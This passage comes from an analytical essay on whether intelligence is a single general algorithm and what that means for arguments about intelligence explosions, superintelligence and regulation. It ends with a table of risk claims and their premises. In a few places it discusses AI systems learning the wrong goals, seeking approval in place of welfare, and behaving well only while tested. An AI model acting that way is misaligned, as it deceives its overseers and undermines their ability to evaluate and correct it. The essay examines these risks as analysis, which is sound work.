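The evidence from the brain supports Byrnes less than he supposes. The ferret experiments suggest that the sensory areas of the cortex learn in a common way, but they don't show that this way of learning is simple or that it accounts for the rest of human intelligence. Michael Nielsen estimated from the genome that the procedure could be as long as 25 million words. One person writing 1,000 correct words every working day would take about 100 years to finish it, well over Byrnes's limit of 30. Byrnes could answer that most of the procedure would already be in place before his count begins,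 or that Nielsen's figure is far too high. Either may be true, but his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends on at least one of them being true.

Byrnes predicts that language models will never found and run a large company without human help, and that they will remain aids to researchers, as a code editor is to a programmer. No model has founded and run such a company on its own. The prediction about research looks doubtful if Anthropic is right that one of its models found a new method for predicting the structure of protein shells.

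If Byrnes is right, much current regulation focuses on the wrong systems. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The program he describes would need thousands of times fewer. He thinks that tens of thousands of groups could train it, and that governments would gain little from watching the big data centres. Whether to regulate AI by the amount of computation used in training depends more heavily on (c) than almost any other question about AI policy.

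### Abilities that improve together

Nate Soares's argument in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022) relies on a weaker premise. He expects that some AI system will at some point start to generalise far beyond its training and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific practice in each. He fears that the system's good behaviour won't generalise in the same way.

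His reason is that an AI system can learn from experience that it is wrong about facts, but not that it has the wrong values. If it is wrong about the strength of steel, its bridge falls down, and it can learn from that. If it has learned to pursue people's approval rather than their welfare, its bridges stand up just as well. Better reasoning will therefore improve its engineering but needn't improve its goals.

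Abilities can leap forward together only if they share something that improves all at once. This is a claim about what a trained system can do, so (b) doesn't establish it. One learning procedure could still produce Kilov's archipelago of separate skills, in which case mastering physics wouldn't bring mastery of psychology. Soares doesn't need (c) either, because the shared ability could be extremely complicated, like whatever is in the weights of a language model. The experiment with invented subjects would bear on his argument more directly than any study of the brain.

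*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* suggests that general intelligence may be something a system either has or lacks, just as a machine either can run any program, given enough memory, or can't. On this view, a system's abilities would rise suddenly when it crossed the threshold. A reader of the post replies that the comparison supports the opposite conclusion, because extremely simple devices can already run any program and there is no higher threshold. If generality works like this, people and perhaps current AI models crossed the threshold long ago, and further improvement is gradual.

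### Services and ordinary technology

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler instead expected AI to develop as a large set of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. One service would be developing new services. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, without any single agent pursuing goals of its own.

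In Drexler's model, AI could speed up its own development very quickly through many tools that improve each other, without needing the unified mind that Good's readers often associate with such rapid progress. So someone can reject the single-algorithm view entirely and still expect explosive progress.

Unlike the narrow services in Drexler's model, the same general models now translate, write code and control robots, and developers let them work for days on open-ended projects. This suggests that customers and companies prefer broad agents to large sets of narrow services, while his model partly depends on them choosing the services. It doesn't refute his proposal as safety advice, since a developer can still give a general model a narrow task and a time limit.

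Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will face similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that risk depends more on how much power people give a system than on how intelligent it is.

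They accept that AI is becoming more general, and describe progress as a ladder on which each step reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. This is compatible with (b). Their forecast relies on the weak form of the contextual claim, that performance varies with surroundings, and on facts about laws, habits and institutions.

Byrnes says it is too cautious to think that people must adapt AI to each new industry, and also too cautious to think, as AI researchers usually do, that AI systems will do the adapting. He thinks no one will have to adapt it, because a future AI system will just learn a subject such as industrial design, as a person would. His example is a system that knows nothing about cryptocurrency, spends a day reading and trying out code, and then understands it better than experts do.

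The cryptocurrency example favours Byrnes, because almost everything about the subject is online. A system couldn't find out in a day whether a new drug damages the liver after five years of use, however well it learned. Hospitals would also want evidence before they trusted the system. Byrnes's objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is strong when the knowledge already exists in writing, but they have the better case when someone has to run a slow trial, even if a single algorithm exists.

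### Whether superintelligence has to be one thing

In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the idea of superintelligence is incoherent, in a statement that Aaronson published with his own reply in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker accepts that the general factor of intelligence is useful for describing differences among people, but he compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, he argues, but that doesn't explain how engines work or how to build a "supervehicle". He also points out that simple programs have long beaten people at parts of IQ tests, such as remembering strings of digits, but cannot cure cancer.

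Pinker then compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. People can build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and no single physiology called "superpower" underlies them all.

This is a good objection to reading (d) as a ranking that rises from mouse to human to machine. It is a weaker objection to the forecast that machines will surpass people at most things. Aaronson replies that an idea can be coherent, in the sense that we would recognise an example of it, whether or not anyone can build one. He would recognise superintelligence in something that surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. He also sees no reason why human brains should be near the physical limit, since the width of the birth canal and a shortage of energy restricted their size.

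Aaronson adds that a sceptic in the 19th century could have asked why anyone would expect one machine to play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult sums, as if the same "superpower" were behind them all. Computers now do all of these, so very different tasks can have a common basis that isn't obvious in advance. But programmers still had to write the music player and the calendar separately, which makes a computer's versatility closer to (a), that some program describes the agent, than to (b).

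Pinker used driving as his test case. He thought AI would take years, if not decades, to surpass people at it, and that any success would come from engineering specific to driving. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities and, by the company's own figures, have fewer crashes that injure people than human drivers do. This happened sooner than the decades he thought it might take, but he was largely right about the engineering, since Waymo relies on special sensors and detailed maps.

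Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that an intelligence explosion needs only an ordinary, fuzzy concept of intelligence. He compares intelligence to strength and imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and get stronger, even if there is no essence of strength. People have already done something similar with intelligence by inventing writing and adding iodine to their diet. He says these examples show only that an explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

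In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to a similar objection. They accept that if one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, there may be no answer to who is smarter. But they think it would be silly to call the siblings equally smart if one were better at one thing and the other at two thousand. Their argument about risk requires only that AI systems get better at an ever-wider range of skills and eventually surpass people at the ones that have immense practical importance.

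This reply works, and it removes the need for (d), but it leaves open how the range widens. If developers have to add each skill on purpose, they could leave out designing viruses or breaking into computers, but leaving out any skill is much harder if skills arrive as a by-product of general training. The contextual view can therefore affect how much control developers have, even where it doesn't rule out the outcome.

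### Whether surroundings are the bottleneck

In a 2017 essay on the intelligence explosion, Chollet argued that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", because the environment was holding progress back. In his view, people already improve their problem-solving through books, computers and institutions, and this loop has produced only steady progress. For example, he argued that physicists achieved about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000.

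There were far more physicists in the second half of the century than in the first, so if they achieved only as much, each one achieved less. This is one of Chollet's better points, and it suggests a multiple below 1 in the terms of Good's argument. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames badly run institutions. His main counterexample is the world economy, which has grown exponentially for a long time although any single input could have become a bottleneck. People found ways around shortages, and he expects smart machines to do the same.

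Chollet also argued that if brains determined how much someone could achieve, people with extremely high IQs would have taken over the world. Yudkowsky answers that all human brains have nearly the same design. If an ability needed ten separate genetic parts, and each was present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection can't build complicated machinery that comes together so rarely, so geniuses must have the ordinary machinery with small variations. We can therefore learn little from differences among people about what a different design could do.

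He also argues that a single system could outdo civilisation. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played one game of chess against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players, and he won. The game is evidence that many brains don't combine efficiently, at least by discussion and voting. It is weaker evidence about building AI, because people can divide that work more easily than the choice of a chess move.

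AI models can now do some of the programming that takes up much of a researcher's time. For example, Anthropic says Fable 5.2 built an operating system in eight days. If brainpower were a bottleneck in AI research, one might expect such help to make the research much faster.

But the gain is limited as long as people do the rest of the work. If an AI system did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the pace would rise by only a third. It would double only when the system did half of the work, and rise tenfold at 90%. A small gain in speed would therefore be weak evidence for Chollet's view, because human thinking could still be the slow part.

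What happens after that depends on how much of the remaining time is spent waiting. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time waiting for experiments to finish, and faster thinking can't shorten the wait. Then even perfect automation of everything else would make research only 2.5 times as fast. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that running AI researchers' brains 1,000 times faster might speed up progress by a factor of 50. That would require waiting to take up no more than about 2% of the original research time. He expected the faster researchers to switch to smaller experiments that needed less computing. This is possible, but many important results in AI have come from very large experiments.

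Even a large increase in research speed would lead to an explosion only if each improvement in AI sped up research by more than the next improvement got harder to find. If a better model makes researchers 20% faster but the next advance takes 40% more work than the last, that advance will take longer to reach. Predicting an explosion therefore requires knowing both how much of the research AI systems can do and how quickly new ideas are getting harder to find.

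Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck seems too strong, because AI researchers spend a good deal of their time thinking and writing code, and a faster thinker would finish that work sooner. His more modest point, that removing one bottleneck exposes another, fits these calculations well. None of this depends on whether intelligence is a single algorithm, since a collection of specialised research programs would face the same wait for experiments.

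### Which premise each argument needs

Oldenburg and colleagues argue that people's conceptions of intelligence shape which risks they take seriously. People who see intelligence as a single capacity worry about superintelligence and look for universal methods of alignment, meaning ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People who see many separate capacities worry more about particular harms, such as bias in courts or lost jobs, and prefer rules for each use of AI. This description of the debate is often accurate, and Oldenburg and colleagues allow for mixed views.

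The worry about deceptive AI systems depends only loosely on the belief that intelligence follows universal principles, though some writers trace it partly to that belief. A specialized system can also learn the wrong goal. If a robot trains only in mazes where the exit has a green door, it may learn to look for green things rather than exits, and nobody will notice until it enters a maze with a green plant. A more capable system might learn to behave well only while people are testing it. Whether it does depends on how training works and on what the system can infer about its situation, not on whether one procedure could learn everything.

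Policy doesn't follow only one of the two views either. Much of the EU's AI Act consists of rules for particular contexts, and Oldenburg and colleagues present it as an example of that approach. But the Act also sets a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, which applies to a model whatever its use.

The table uses the middle form of the contextual view, which holds that ability exists only relative to a class of environments. If the strong form were true, claims about an AI system would have to be about the system together with its surroundings, but a dangerous combination would be just as dangerous.

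| Risk claim | Premise it needs | What remains if the contextual view is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems improve AI systems in a runaway process (Good) | Skill at AI research, and gains that don't shrink too fast; not (b), (c) or (d) | The process could still happen, but slow experiments might limit its speed |
| A small group suddenly builds superintelligence on cheap hardware (Byrnes; similar to Yudkowsky in 2008) | (b) and (c), with very low computing needs | Very little |
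| Abilities leap forward together while good behaviour doesn't (Soares) | One general ability in the trained system, which (b) alone doesn't guarantee | Smaller leaps among related skills |
| AI stands far above people on a single scale of intelligence | (d) | Only comparisons within a stated range of tasks |
| AI surpasses people at most skills that confer power (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Growing breadth of skill, from one procedure or many | Nearly all of it, though developers may have more control over which skills arrive |
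| An AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend | Training that fails to fix the goal, and enough skill to do harm | All of it, with more need to test each setting |
| People misuse AI, or rely on it where it fails | Skill at the task in question | All of it, and failures in unfamiliar settings become more likely |
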